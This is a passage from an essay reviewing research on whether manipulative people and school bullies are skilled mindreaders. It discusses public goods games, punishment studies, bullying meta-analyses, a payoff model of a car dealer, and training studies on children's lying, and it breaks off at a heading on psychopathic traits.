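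Suppose everyone receives 100 units. If all five contribute 60, each ends the round with 160. If one of them contributes only 10, he ends with 190 and the others with 140. He gains 30 units, and the other four lose 80 between them. A player gets back only 0.4 units for each unit he contributes, so he earns more in any single round by contributing nothing.

The students played a cooperative version of the game, in which everyone kept what they earned, and a competitive version, in which only the highest earner in each group was paid. More Machiavellian students contributed less in the cooperative version (r = -0.292), but the relationship in the competitive version was weaker and not clearly different from zero (r = -0.135). In both versions, students with high Machiavellianism scores earned roughly 0.6 standard deviations more, relative to their group, than those with low scores.

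This looks like evidence of skill, but it follows from the rules of the game. If *E* is the sum each player receives, *cᵢ* the contribution of a given player, *c̄* the average contribution and *S* the equal share from the doubled pool, then

- the player earns *E* - *cᵢ* + *S*;
- the average player earns *E* - *c̄* + *S*;
- the difference is *c̄* - *cᵢ*.

A player who contributes less than average therefore earns more than average by the same amount. He can do this without watching the other players or working out what they think.

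Many people cooperate conditionally, which means that they contribute when others do and cut back when others don't. An exploiter who watched their partners and understood this might contribute just enough to keep them contributing. But Czibor's results don't suggest that the most Machiavellian students usually did so. In the cooperative game, free-riders, who contributed little or nothing, averaged 108.7 on the Mach-IV. Conditional cooperators, who adjusted most to their partners, averaged 104.2, and altruists, who contributed generously whatever the others did, averaged 97.3. The free-riders did well compared with the rest of their own group, but their total winnings did not stand out, because their partners responded by contributing less.

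The students' explanations of their decisions weakly support the idea that Machiavellians approach these games more analytically. After the cooperative game, students who were more Machiavellian used fewer words such as "we". After the competitive game, they tended to use more verbs about thinking, although this could have been due to chance.

*Abusing Good Intentions* (Bereczkei, Szabo and Czibor, 2015) used a cooperative and a competitive game to study how Machiavellians switch between responses to maximise their profit. Players already know from the rules which game they are in, so they can switch without much monitoring. A better test of monitoring would be to change a partner's behaviour partway through a game and check whether Machiavellians notice sooner than others.

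Machiavellian people do not always earn more. Paál had 80 students play a competitive version of the game in groups of four for ten rounds, with cash prizes that depended on their final rank. More Machiavellian students again contributed less (r = -0.322), but they also made lower profits (r = -0.235). This result doesn't contradict Czibor's, because Paál compared players across groups as well as within them, and a free-rider can earn more than his own partners but less than people in a more generous group. Machiavellians may therefore do better than the people they exploit but worse than people who cooperate with each other.

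### Responding to the threat of punishment

Exploiters also need to know when they will go unpunished. Spitzer, Fischbacher and colleagues (2007), in *The Neural Signature of Social Norm Compliance*, scanned people's brains while they decided how much money to share. According to Scientific American's *Crime and Punishment*, the participants were 23 male students, who each had 100 units to divide with an anonymous partner. In some rounds the partner had to accept the offer, and in others he could punish an unfair offer by taking away some or all of the participant's money.

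The most Machiavellian students gave little or nothing when their partner could not punish them, and just enough to avoid punishment when he could. Ernst Fehr, the economist who led the research, told Scientific American that such people "seem to have a fine sense of when punishment is in the air". They also had more activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region that Spitzer and colleagues associate with assessing the threat of punishment.

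But the players in this experiment didn't need to sense whether punishment was possible, because the researchers told both of them before each round. The students had to judge only how much would satisfy the partner, and an equal split is an obvious answer. Someone with no special insight could do well by keeping the money when the partner couldn't retaliate and sharing it when he could. Most people presumably know this, but Machiavellians seem more willing to keep the money when they can't be punished.

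The study also had only 23 participants, so a correlation had to be above 0.41 to reach significance. It could therefore have detected only a fairly strong relationship, and may have exaggerated its strength. Another problem, raised in Scientific American's *Why the Brain Follows the Rules*, is that giving the partner the power to punish also gives him more status and makes it less acceptable to keep everything. Some of the students may have shared more because they thought the partner now deserved it. This explanation seems less likely for people who gave him almost nothing when he was powerless, but the experiment can't rule it out.

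Outside the laboratory, the threat is often just a bad reputation. *The Presence of Others, Prosocial Traits, Machiavellianism* describes a study in which people could volunteer for charity work, either in public or anonymously. People with prosocial traits behaved similarly in both conditions, while the effect of Machiavellianism depended strongly on the situation. As in the sharing experiment, people need no unusual insight to know whether others are watching.

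Paál's game also included punishment, but the result was different. From the sixth round on, players could pay to take points away from each other. The gap in contributions between Machiavellians and the other students did not narrow at once, although it should have if Machiavellians were especially responsive to the threat. The correlation between Machiavellianism and contributions went from -0.313 in the fifth round to -0.333 in the sixth. It shrank almost to zero by the tenth, but contributions fell throughout the game, so the other students may have become less generous.

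The difference in who did the punishing may explain the two experiments' differing results. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, a fair offer gave the partner no grievance. In Paál's game, the players were competing for prizes, so they had a reason to take points from any rival, fair or not, and those who contributed more were not clearly safer. Players who were good at avoiding predictable punishment would have had little to guide them there.

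### Expecting the worst of people

A cynic may be right about others without knowing much about them. The Machiavellian Personality Scale, which Niemi and Young (2013) used in *Caring across Boundaries versus Keeping Boundaries Intact*, includes among its distrust items the statement that other people are always planning to take advantage of the situation at the respondent's expense. Someone who believes this will expect every partner to be selfish, and how often he is right will depend on how many of them are.

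Czibor's two games give a rough idea of how much this varies. The table shows how she classified the students' strategies.

| Strategy | Cooperative game | Competitive game |
|---|---|---|
| Free-rider | 24% | 26% |
| Conditional cooperator | 27% | 41% |
| Altruist | 38% | 16% |
| Other | 11% | 17% |

A player who assumed that none of his partners would be an altruist would be right about 62% of them in the cooperative game and 84% in the competitive one. He would be more accurate in the competitive game even though he made the same assumption in both and learned nothing about any of his partners. Someone who saw him play only competitive games might think he was a good judge of character.

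The assumption that everyone is out for himself can also be wrong without harming the player who holds it. Only about a quarter of the students were free-riders even in the competitive game, so it describes them poorly. But a player who contributes nothing because of it still has a good chance of winning, because the rules reward low contributions whatever his partners are like. The assumption hurts him more in a cooperative game, where partners who would have kept contributing may stop when he doesn't join in. He may then think their stopping proves he was right about them.

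No experiment seems to have tested whether Machiavellians succeed in this way. Existing evidence doesn't suggest that cynicism makes people more insightful, since cynical participants did worse on the Eyes test in France and no better than others in the study of 461 students.

Success may also depend on being willing to do what others won't. In *Machiavelli as a poker mate* (Palomaki, 2016), online poker players decided whether to bluff in a series of realistic hands. Machiavellian players did not bluff more often, but their bluffs were bigger. They also said they were more upset when an opponent tricked them by playing a strong hand as if it were weak. A player whose large bluff works may just have been willing to risk more money on a guess, even though it can look as if they read the opponent brilliantly.

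### Telling mindreading from its substitutes

All these ways of exploiting people rely on regularities in their behaviour. To show that someone is reading minds rather than predicting from past behaviour, researchers need situations in which two people behave alike but have different beliefs or intentions.

The public goods game would be easy to adapt to test whether players consider what their partners believe. Suppose two partners each contributed 10 units out of 100 in the last round. One understood the rules and wanted to keep his money. The other thought the experimenter would halve the pool, and has just learned that it is doubled. A player who only tracks behaviour will expect both to contribute about 10 again, and a cynic will expect little from either. A player who considers their beliefs will expect more from the partner who was mistaken. Researchers could pay participants for accurate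 predictions, which would also show whether Machiavellians do better when they have something to gain.

A similar change would make the sharing experiment more informative: the participant could learn that his partner is able to punish him but doesn't know it. Someone who follows the rule about retaliation will share the money because punishment is possible, but a selfish mindreader will keep it because a partner who thinks he is powerless won't try to punish him. As in the Maxi test, the participant has to set aside what he knows and act on what his partner believes.

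Few results support the idea that manipulators are skilled mindreaders. The strongest support probably comes from the Conflict Stories Task, which Szabó developed with her colleagues at Pécs. She argues that general tests of mindreading may not measure what manipulators are good at. In her task, participants answer questions about the mental states of characters in stories about conflict and manipulation. After using it in three studies, she concluded that Machiavellianism goes with advanced understanding, while psychopathy goes with limited understanding.

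Suspicion could also produce this result. If a character in a story really is scheming, a cynic who always suspects a scheme will give the right answer. A convincing test has to include characters who look as if they are scheming but are sincere, and penalise participants for accusing them, as the faux pas test penalises people who see insults where there are none. Machiavellians did no better than others on Paál's stories, most of which also involved deception, so the subject matter alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Nobody appears to have published a study between 2024 and 2026 that separates Machiavellians' accuracy from their suspicion, or their understanding of a partner's beliefs from their memory of what the partner did last time.

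## Whether children who bully understand their victims and followers

Many psychologists once thought school bullies were strong, aggressive and bad at understanding other people. This view grew out of research on aggressive children in general. In 1994 the American psychologists Nicki Crick and Kenneth Dodge described how a child handles a social situation in steps. The child notices cues, interprets them, settles on a goal, thinks of possible responses, weighs them and acts on one. Mistakes in the early steps can lead to violence. For example, a boy who is bumped in a corridor may miss his classmate's apologetic look, take the bump for an attack and hit back.

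*Mentalizing Emotions and Social Cognition in Bullies and Victims* outlines how this model applies to bullying. According to the model, bullies notice only certain cues, interpret them in a biased way and think of few responses to conflict. In 1997, Peter Randall called them socially blind.

Unlike the boy in the corridor, who reacts in anger to something he thinks a classmate has done to him, a typical bully repeatedly targets a weaker child who may have done nothing, usually in front of others. Sutton, Smith and Swettenham (1999), in *Bullying and 'Theory of Mind'*, argued that some bullies need to understand people well, because they organise other children and hurt their victims in subtle ways without getting caught. They expected this skill to matter most to ringleaders and in indirect bullying, such as spreading rumours or shutting someone out, which they described as more common among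 girls.

### What a ringleader has to work out

Suppose Kate, who is ten, wants to turn her class against Ruth. She tells two friends that Ruth called them babies. The lie works only if the friends don't know what Ruth said and would mind being thought childish. Kate also has to judge whether Ruth will tell a teacher or be too ashamed. When a teacher asks, Kate says it was all a game, and she needs her friends to realise what she wants the teacher to believe. Kate is keeping track of what four people know, and her excuse depends on what her friends think about the teacher's beliefs, much as in a second-order false-belief task.

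A ringleader might also manage with much less insight. Anyone can see that a child who sits alone at lunch has nobody to defend her. Kate can pinch Ruth when the teacher's back is turned without considering what the teacher believes. Kate's friends may join in because she is popular or because they fear being next. Like the Machiavellians who profit simply by contributing less, a ringleader can succeed without special insight, so researchers have to test for it directly.

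If ringleaders do read minds well, the skill may result from the bullying. Bullying is repeated, so a child who keeps looking for new ways to upset someone gets plenty of practice at it.

### The study of 193 children

The same three psychologists tested their idea in *Social cognition and bullying* (1999). They scored 193 children aged 7 to 10 on how well they understood what characters in stories believed and felt. Ringleaders of bullying scored higher than followers (the assistants and reinforcers), victims and defenders.

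The newspaper article *Young bullies graduate to the board* (Laurance, 1996) had already reported a conference talk about the study, in which 72 children at three south London schools heard 11 stories. According to the article, the ringleaders understood other people's thoughts better than their classmates did, but not other people's feelings. Jon Sutton told the conference that this gap "makes ringleaders such cold and effective bullies" and that such children could make good managers.

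The 72 children were presumably an early part of the same project. The 1999 abstract reports an advantage on the stories as a whole, but not the gap between scores on questions about thoughts and questions about feelings. With 72 children divided among several roles, each group is small, so a group can easily score better on one kind of question than the other by chance. The gap is therefore weak evidence for the popular picture of the cold child who knows what others think but not what they feel.

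The larger study is good evidence that ringleaders are not generally poor at understanding others, but weaker evidence that they are exceptionally good at it, because it reports an advantage over followers, victims and defenders but not over outsiders. Ringleaders may also have done better than followers because children who lead any group, whether or not it bullies, tend to understand its members.

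### Whether a harmful aim counts as incompetence

Crick and Dodge objected in a comment the same year that superiority is in the eye of the beholder. They took social competence to include a child's aims as well as how accurately the child understands others. In their model, Kate notices the right cues and interprets them correctly, but she chooses a bad goal and thinks too well of cruelty as a way to reach it. Her processing still goes wrong, but at a later stage than the corridor boy's.

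Sutton and colleagues answered that behaviour can be socially undesirable without being incompetent. On their view, Kate is skilled if she understands the situation and gets what she wants from it, even if adults disapprove. Sutton (2000), in *Bullies*, raised the possibility that bullying is a common choice that makes sense in certain social environments, and that psychologists are too quick to treat it as a disorder.

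Part of this is a disagreement about the word "competence". If competence requires decent aims, bullies are incompetent by definition, whatever their test scores. Sutton and colleagues' usage is more helpful for finding out whether people can understand others and still harm them, because it leaves the answer open. There is also some evidence that bullying gets children what they want. In *Differences in the early stages of social information processing*, Guy, Lee and Wolke cite research in which bullies often had high status and a reputation for popularity, although many classmates disliked them.

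The two sides also disagreed about whether bullies make mistakes in noticing and interpreting cues. Guy and colleagues screened 2,782 pupils aged 11 to 16 at five British secondary schools and then tested 723 of them. The pupils named the expressions in eight photographs from the children's version of the Eyes test. They also looked at eight ambiguous scenes, such as two boys laughing near a third, and chose among explanations that ranged from innocent to hostile. Bullying was unrelated to performance on either task, but victims saw more hostility in the scenes.

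These results count equally against a marked deficit and a marked talent in the early steps. The tasks could have missed small differences, because eight photographs give only a rough score and the answers to the ambiguous scenes had low internal consistency (0.56). They also didn't require anyone to work out a false belief, which Kate's lies depend on.

### The advantage disappears in the pooled results

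*A Meta-Analytic Review on the Social–Emotional Intelligence Correlates* (Imuta, Song and colleagues, 2022) combined 128 studies of 187,454 children and adolescents aged 3 to 18. The table shows how strongly each role in bullying correlated with four abilities or tendencies.

| Role | Cognitive theory of mind | Affective theory of mind | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
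| Bully | 0.00 | -0.04 | -0.14 | -0.18 |
| Follower | 0.08 | 0.07 | -0.11 | -0.22 |
| Victim | 0.04 | 0.06 | -0.04 | -0.01 |
| Defender | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Outsider | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.00 | -0.04 |

Bullies were average at inferring beliefs and intentions. The 95% interval runs from -0.13 to 0.13, so as a group they could have a small advantage or deficit, but not a large one. They were no better at inferring thoughts than feelings, which is further evidence against the gap described in the newspaper report.

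The order of the roles also differs from that in the 1999 study. Followers did slightly better than bullies, though the intervals overlap, and only defending had a clear link to mindreading. Imuta and colleagues list a 2006 study by Gianluca Gini both among those in which better mindreading went with bullying and among those in which defenders understood others well. A child who wants to stop Kate has to work out what she is planning, who would back down if challenged and what would comfort Ruth, so defending may take at least as much understanding as bullying.

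The empathy columns seem to show that bullies understand people normally but don't care about them. Imuta and colleagues conclude roughly the same, writing that bullies are neither oafish nor particularly skilled manipulators, and that they may lack the motivation to consider others. But this contrast between understanding and caring could come from the methods, because every study in the review measured empathy with questionnaires and theory of mind with tasks. The cognitive empathy scores are weak evidence of skill because they come from ratings by the children themselves or by their parents and teachers.

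Some of the link between bullying and low empathy may also come from asking the same child about both, since a child willing to admit to bullying people may be just as willing to admit not caring how they feel. Across all four measures, the average correlation was -0.17 when children reported their own bullying and -0.07 when classmates reported it. But this difference was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for the children's ages and which ability each study measured.

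*A meta-analytic review of the association between theory of mind and aggression* (Ekerim-Akbulut, Yavuz-Muren and colleagues, 2024) combined 83 studies with 41,650 participants. More aggressive people did worse on theory of mind overall (r = -0.15), and this was true of every type of aggression the review examined except bullying, which was unrelated to theory of mind. This suggests that the older view was mistaken mainly in treating bullying as just another kind of aggression. Poor mindreading may well contribute to fights like the one in the corridor without being a typical cause of bullying.

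### Why individual studies disagree

A pooled correlation of zero could hide real differences. Imuta and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation in their results for bullies came from differences between studies, which tested children of very different ages and defined bullies in different ways.

Age probably explains some of the disagreement. *The Nature of Bullying in Early Childhood* (Monks, 2000) studied 104 children aged 4 to 6 at four London primary schools and found no superior theory of mind among the bullies. The children could name classmates who bullied, were bullied or defended others, but did not pick out all the roles that older children recognise. Young bullies also tended to be physically strong and disliked. They had no loyal followers to organise, and bullying at this age is mostly done face to face, so they had less use for the skills that Sutton and colleagues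 had in mind.

Shakoor and colleagues (2012) found that poor mindreading at age five predicted later involvement in bullying. *Theory of Mind and physical bullying in preschool children* cites this as evidence that bullies have poorer theory of mind early in life, but "involvement" includes being bullied. A child who was behind at five could also have caught up by ten, so the finding is compatible with some older ringleaders reading minds well.

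If bullies became better at mindreading as bullying became more organised, mindreading should correlate more positively with bullying in older children. Imuta and colleagues found that the overall correlation with bullying became more negative with age, from -0.12 in elementary school to -0.23 in high school. However, these figures combine mindreading with empathy, so they don't settle the question.

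Some bullies are also victims, and they may bully for different reasons. *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims* describes a proposal that children who only bully want status or their own way, while bully-victims lash out in anger or at a perceived threat, and that only bully-victims have poor theory of mind. If so, a study that grouped them together could find no difference between bullies and other children, even if those who only bullied were unusually perceptive. A child may also know exactly how a victim feels and not think it a reason to stop. Gasser and Keller (2009), who also distinguished bullies from bully-victims, examined both understanding and moral motivation, which is how much it matters to a child to do what is right.

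When children who only bully are studied separately from those who are also bullied, there is little evidence that either group is especially good at reading minds. Guy and colleagues separated the groups and found that pupils who only bullied were neither better nor worse than others at reading expressions and intentions. Imuta and colleagues found just 12 studies of bully-victims, and nearly all used self-report empathy questionnaires, so we can't tell from them how well bully-victims read minds.

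Studies can also confuse ringleaders with followers. Guy and colleagues' questionnaire asked pupils how often they had done things such as hitting someone or spreading lies. Kate and a friend who repeats her rumour could give the same answers, though only Kate had to invent it. Classmates are more likely to know who started something, but they may not name the cleverest ringleaders. Any of these mistakes would make a real advantage among ringleaders harder to detect.

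Sutton and colleagues' prediction about indirect bullying has found no more support than their prediction about ringleaders, but it has not had a fair test. The pooled results again combine empathy with theory of mind, and this combined measure correlated at -0.15 with physical bullying, -0.14 with verbal bullying, and -0.14 with relational bullying, which damages the victim's friendships or social standing. The questionnaire results could therefore hide a link between spreading rumours and mindreading. Children who bully relationally also tend to bully overtly. Monks cites studies in which overt and relational aggression correlated at between 0.58 and 0.87, so few children spread rumours but never hit or threaten anyone.

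In story tests, the child has to follow a story and explain it in words, so articulate children will score higher. They may also be better at persuading classmates to join in bullying, so ringleaders could do well on the tests because they are good with language. To rule this out, researchers need to measure verbal ability and check whether ringleaders still score higher than equally articulate classmates.

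Asking about people the child knows would also help. Researchers could ask a ringleader to predict which classmates would believe a rumour, laugh at a joke about the victim or tell a teacher, then compare the predictions with what those classmates said privately. This would be much closer to what Kate does than a story about strangers, and would show whether she knows her classmates better than other children do.

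### Popular and narcissistic ringleaders

Imuta and colleagues suggest that skilled and unskilled bullies may cancel each other out when they are grouped together. They rely on *Clueless or powerful?* (2010), which used classmates' nominations to identify 120 bullies among 806 eighth-graders. The study grouped bullies with similar characteristics and found three types among both boys and girls, one of which was popular and socially intelligent. According to Imuta and colleagues, other bullies had low status and slight deficits in social intelligence, and may have been reacting to perceived threats.

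Sorting of this kind shows that bullies differ from one another, as any large group of teenagers would. It doesn't show that socially intelligent teenagers are more common among bullies than among their classmates. If both socially intelligent and unskilled teenagers were more common among bullies, bullies' scores should be more spread out than other children's. But the difference would be hard to detect. Suppose that half of all bullies belonged to a group averaging 0.3 standard deviations above other children and half to a group averaging 0.3 below. The standard deviation of bullies' scores would then be √(1 + 0.3²), or about 1.04, times that of other children. A study would need roughly 4,000 bullies and 4,000 other children to have an 80% chance of detecting this. Researchers will do better to predict in advance which bullies are skilled.

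Stellwagen and Kerig (2012), in *Ringleader Bullying*, predicted that narcissism and mindreading would each go with more ringleading, and that children high in both would lead the most bullying, because they would have the desire to victimise others and the skill to organise it. They studied 100 patients aged 10 to 15 at a state psychiatric hospital in the southeastern United States. Psychiatrists rated the patients' narcissism, which includes a sense of entitlement, and teachers who spent all day with them rated how often they started and organised bullying. The patients explained characters' behaviour in 11 stories, two of them based on Sutton and colleagues' test. In the easiest story, a girl breaks a lamp and blames the dog. Patients earned a point for saying that she wanted to stay out of trouble, and none for suggesting that the dog might have done it.

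Contrary to the researchers' expectation, mindreading alone was unrelated to ringleading (r = -0.02), while narcissism was fairly closely related to it (r = 0.43). Each extra point on the mindreading stories went with 0.92 more points on the 20-point bullying scale among highly narcissistic patients, 0.83 fewer among patients low in narcissism, and almost no change among those in between.

One would expect this pattern if understanding people helped children do whatever they already wanted to do. But very few patients were at the extremes. The table shows their number and their ringleading scores.

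| Narcissism | Mindreading | Patients | Low ringleading | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Low | High | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| High | Low | 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| High | Medium | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| High | High | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Only four patients were high in both narcissism and mindreading, and three of them were among the worst ringleaders. None of the eight highly narcissistic patients with average mindreading bullied that much, so bullying didn't rise steadily with mindreading in this group. Stellwagen and Kerig also tried the same analysis with impulsivity and with callous-unemotional traits, and neither affected the link between mindreading and bullying. Three tests at the usual significance threshold have about a 14% chance of producing at least one false positive.

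The paper's main regression table gives the combined effect of narcissism and mindreading a minus sign, which would mean that mindreading went with less bullying as narcissism rose. The conclusion in the text is the opposite, and the counts above fit it, so the minus sign is probably a misprint. Even so, the result may not apply to ordinary classrooms, because bullying was so common on these wards that a medium score would have been very high in an ordinary school.

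At most a minority of bullies are therefore skilled manipulators, most plausibly older ringleaders who are popular, want power over their classmates and are not victims themselves. These children are probably easy to remember, because their bullying is elaborate and adults are slow to catch them. Most bullies seem to understand other children about as well as their classmates do, which is well enough to know that a victim is miserable.

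## What decides whether understanding others leads to help or harm

A bully and a defender may both see that a girl is ashamed, yet one mocks her and the other goes to sit with her. The obvious explanation is that they want different things for her. A simple model of choice makes this more precise. For each thing a person could do, they predict how someone else will respond and what both of them will end up with. They then choose whatever has the highest value of

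own payoff + *w* × the other person's payoff.

Mindreading supplies the prediction. The weight *w* is how much the other person's gains and losses count compared with one's own. It is 1 for someone who counts them equally, 0 for someone completely selfish, and negative for someone who would accept a loss to see the other lose. Skill at prediction doesn't determine *w*, so the model allows for a person who understands others perfectly and doesn't care about them at all.

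Psychologists measure social value orientation, which is close to *w*, by asking people to divide points with a stranger. Suppose the options are 500 points each, 560 for oneself and 300 for the stranger, or 500 for oneself and 100 for the stranger. In the model, someone with a *w* above 0.3 chooses the equal split, someone with a *w* below -0.3 chooses the third option, giving up 60 points to put the stranger further behind, and everyone in between takes the 560. Derks, Van Scheppingen and colleagues (2015), in *Trust and mindreading in adolescents*, gave students nine choices of this kind. They called students who consistently chose equal splits prosocial, and those who consistently chose either of the other options proself.

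### A dealer and two kinds of buyer

Suppose a car dealer can either describe a car honestly or hide that it has been in a crash. Half of his buyers are credulous and believe the lie with probability 0.9, while the other half are sceptical and believe it with probability 0.1.

| | Dealer | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sale | 2 | 2 |
| Lie that the buyer believes | 10 | -10 |
| Lie that the buyer rejects | -7 | 0 |

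If a selfish dealer can't tell the buyers apart, half of them will believe his lie. Lying is then worth an average of 0.5 × 10 - 0.5 × 7 = 1.5. Honesty is worth 2, so he tells the truth.

If the dealer learns to tell credulous buyers from sceptical ones, a lie to a credulous buyer is worth 0.9 × 10 - 0.1 × 7, or 8.3, while a lie to a sceptical one is worth -5.3. He therefore lies to the credulous and is honest with the sceptical, and his average rises from 2 to 5.15. The credulous buyers now lose 9 on average, so the average for all buyers falls from 2 to -3.5. The dealer is no less kind than before, but he can now tell which buyers are likely to believe him.

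Suppose that he cares about the buyers to some degree, *w*. Lying to a credulous buyer is then worth 8.3 - 9*w* to him, and honesty is worth 2 + 2*w*. If *w* is above about 0.57, he is better off being honest, even though he knows exactly who would fall for the lie.

Knowledge can also make a caring dealer more helpful. Suppose he sells small cars and vans and earns 2 on either. Half of his buyers need a small car and half need a van, and the right vehicle is worth 6 to them while the wrong one is worth nothing. Buyers get 3 on average if he has to guess what they need, and 6 if he can work it out. Since he earns the same either way, a selfish dealer has no reason to make the effort, but a dealer with any *w* above zero does. If the wrong vehicle earned him 3 instead of 2, he would need a *w* above one sixth to sell the right one.

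Exploitation can require little skill. A dealer selling a crashed car will profit by lying to buyers who look credulous to him, even if he judges only 60% of buyers correctly.

| Dealer | What he does | Dealer's average | Buyers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, can't tell buyers apart | Is honest with everyone | 2 | 2 |
| Selfish, right about 60% of buyers | Lies to those who look credulous | 2.43 | -1.9 |
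| Selfish, right about every buyer | Lies to the credulous | 5.15 | -3.5 |
| *w* above 0.57, right about every buyer | Is honest with everyone | 2 | 2 |

The dealer who is right 60% of the time makes only 14% of the extra profit that a perfect judge of character would make, but he does 71% of the damage. With these payoffs, lying becomes profitable once he is right about 54% of the time, barely above chance. Psychopathic people's slight deficit in mindreading could therefore reduce their gains and still leave them able to do a lot of harm.

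Better mindreading doesn't always make a selfish person more harmful. If 60% of the buyers were credulous instead of half, a dealer who couldn't tell them apart would lie to everyone, because 58% would believe him. The buyers would then lose 5.8 on average. If he learned to tell them apart, he would stop lying to the sceptical ones, and the average loss would fall to 4.6.

Among other things, the model leaves out moral principles. Some people won't lie even when they would gain from it and don't care about the victim, because they think lying is wrong. A person may also give different weights to different people. A man who cheats widows, for example, may be devoted to his daughter. The model's most disputable assumption is that a person's weight *w* doesn't depend on how well they understand others.

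### What children do with better mindreading

An experiment can improve people's mindreading without changing their motives. Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) did this with three-year-olds in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*. Each child hid a sweet under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and looked wherever the child pointed. If she found the sweet, she kept it, so the child could win it only by lying. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, the researchers selected 42 children who told the truth ten times in a row.

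Some of these children then had six training sessions on what other people believe. In one exercise, they discovered that a pencil box contained something other than pencils and had to say what a person who hadn't looked inside would expect to find. The other children practised reasoning about quantities. When they all played the hiding game again, the children trained on beliefs lied in about six rounds out of ten and the others in fewer than two, as South Carolina Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015) reports. The difference lasted at least a month.

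The children had wanted the sweets all along and were unhappy to lose them. The training did not encourage them to want sweets more or to care less about the experimenter, so it most likely taught them a way to get what they wanted. This is good evidence that mindreading helps children to deceive, but weak evidence that it makes them willing to hurt anyone, because losing a sweet does an adult little harm and tricking her is largely the point of the game.

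The training may also have worked only because the children played the same game repeatedly. Heinrich and Liszkowski (2021), in *Three-year-olds’ spontaneous lying in a novel interaction-based paradigm*, point out that children in these experiments learn from the experimenter's feedback and might not lie in a new situation. False-belief understanding also seems to matter less for lying when children aren't trained. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 children three times, about four months apart. Children who understood that people can want and know different things went on to lie more, but children who understood false beliefs did not.

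Similar training can also lead children to tell kind lies. In *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* (2024), Gao, Chen and colleagues gave children aged 9 and 10 a disappointing present, such as a garbage bag or a crumpled piece of paper. The researcher who gave it said she had chosen it herself and asked whether they liked it. The study continued with 66 children who had told her the truth. Over four weeks, some discussed stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, bluffs and jokes, while the rest discussed stories about physical events. Two weeks later, the first group averaged 0.81 on a two-point scale of kind lying, and the second averaged 0.21.

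The difference had disappeared six months later. One student teacher had taught all the children in the first group and another had taught the rest, so the teachers could also have contributed to the difference. A child who praises a garbage bag may only be avoiding an awkward moment, rather than sparing the experimenter's feelings. Still, the children seem to have used better mindreading for opposite purposes in the two experiments, to win a sweet from the experimenter in one and to spare her feelings in the other.

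Heinrich and Liszkowski found that the same three-year-olds could use their understanding of others to help or to mislead. The children knew which of two boxes held some stickers, and a puppet came looking for the stickers. Nearly all the children showed a friendly puppet the right box. When the puppet was a rival who wanted to steal the stickers, about half pointed to the wrong box before it asked. They misled the rival more often than the friend even when the stickers belonged to another puppet and the children had nothing to gain. A lie could therefore harm one puppet and help another, and how the children used their understanding depended on which puppet they sided with.

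Two meta-analyses are consistent with this. *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged 2 to 12 and found that better mindreaders helped, comforted and cooperated somewhat more (r = 0.19), whether the test was about thoughts or feelings. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found that better mindreaders were also somewhat better liars (r = 0.23). The link was strongest for keeping up a lie under further questions and weakest for telling one spontaneously. Gao and colleagues, discussing this review, note that the link was about equally strong for selfish and kind lies.

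Children who are better at mindreading tend to be kinder, but they also tend to tell more selfish lies. We would expect fewer such lies if mindreading brought concern for others with it. Both relationships are weak, with mindreading accounting for about 4% of the variation in prosocial behaviour and 5% of the variation in lying. Age may explain part of each correlation, because older children are better at mindreading and at most other social skills.

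The link with kindness may also depend on age. In *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior*, a stranger asked young people to do an extra task and made clear that they could refuse. Better mindreaders were more helpful among the children but less helpful among the adolescents. Perhaps the more perceptive adolescents saw that refusing would have no consequences for them. If so, they understood the situation better but cared less about the stranger's convenience, which is consistent with the model.

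### Trust among self-interested adolescents

Few studies measure both how well people read minds and how much they care about others' payoffs. Derks and colleagues did so with 155 Dutch students aged about 15, who played five rounds of a trust game. In each round, the students had an imaginary €6 and could send some of it to a supposed partner at another school. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and a computer program playing the partner decided how much to return. The students also took a shortened children's version of the Eyes test.

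Among the 94 prosocial students, test scores were unrelated to how much they sent. Among the 61 proself students, each extra correct answer was associated with sending about €0.79 less of the €30 available over the five rounds. Derks and colleagues suggest that perceptive proself students realized a partner could exploit them.

The model gives a reason why only the proself students should differ in this way. Let *s* be the share of the tripled money that a partner returns. Sending €1 changes the student's own payoff by 3*s* - 1 and the partner's by 3(1 - *s*). A selfish student should therefore send money only if they expect *s* to be more than a third, so their decision depends on predicting what the partner will do. A student with a *w* between one third and 1 should send it whatever share they expect back. But the model also implies that such a student should send all their money, and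 the prosocial students sent only about half. They may have wanted a fair outcome as well as a large total.

A student who sends nothing is being cautious and takes nothing from anyone. Students could exploit someone when they changed roles and decided how much to return. Proself students returned less than prosocial ones, but across the whole group better mindreaders returned slightly more (r = 0.12), though this could have been due to chance.

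It isn't clear that the distrustful students had judged their partners correctly either. The program returned a third of the money on average, so a student who sent the same amount every time would have broken even. Nobody saw their partner's eyes or any other sign of what the partner was thinking. More intelligent students may also have done better on the Eyes test and noticed the risk sooner. The analysis controlled for age and sex but not for the level of school the students attended.

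An even smaller study also linked mindreading to wariness. In *Judging Strangers' Trustworthiness is Associated with Theory of Mind Skills* (Prevost, Brodeur and colleagues, 2015), 14 healthy adults rated how trustworthy the people in the Eyes test looked. Those who scored higher on the test gave lower ratings (r = -0.66). With 14 people, the true correlation could be from about -0.2 to -0.9. The better mindreaders mostly gave ratings near the middle of the scale, so they may just have been less willing to trust a photograph.

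Stellwagen and Kerig's study is a closer match for exploitation. It found that mindreading was associated with more ringleading only among highly narcissistic patients, but it included few of them. Showing whether *w* determines what people do with their skill would require a larger study with a real opportunity to profit at someone's expense.

### Psychopathic traits in games and negotiation

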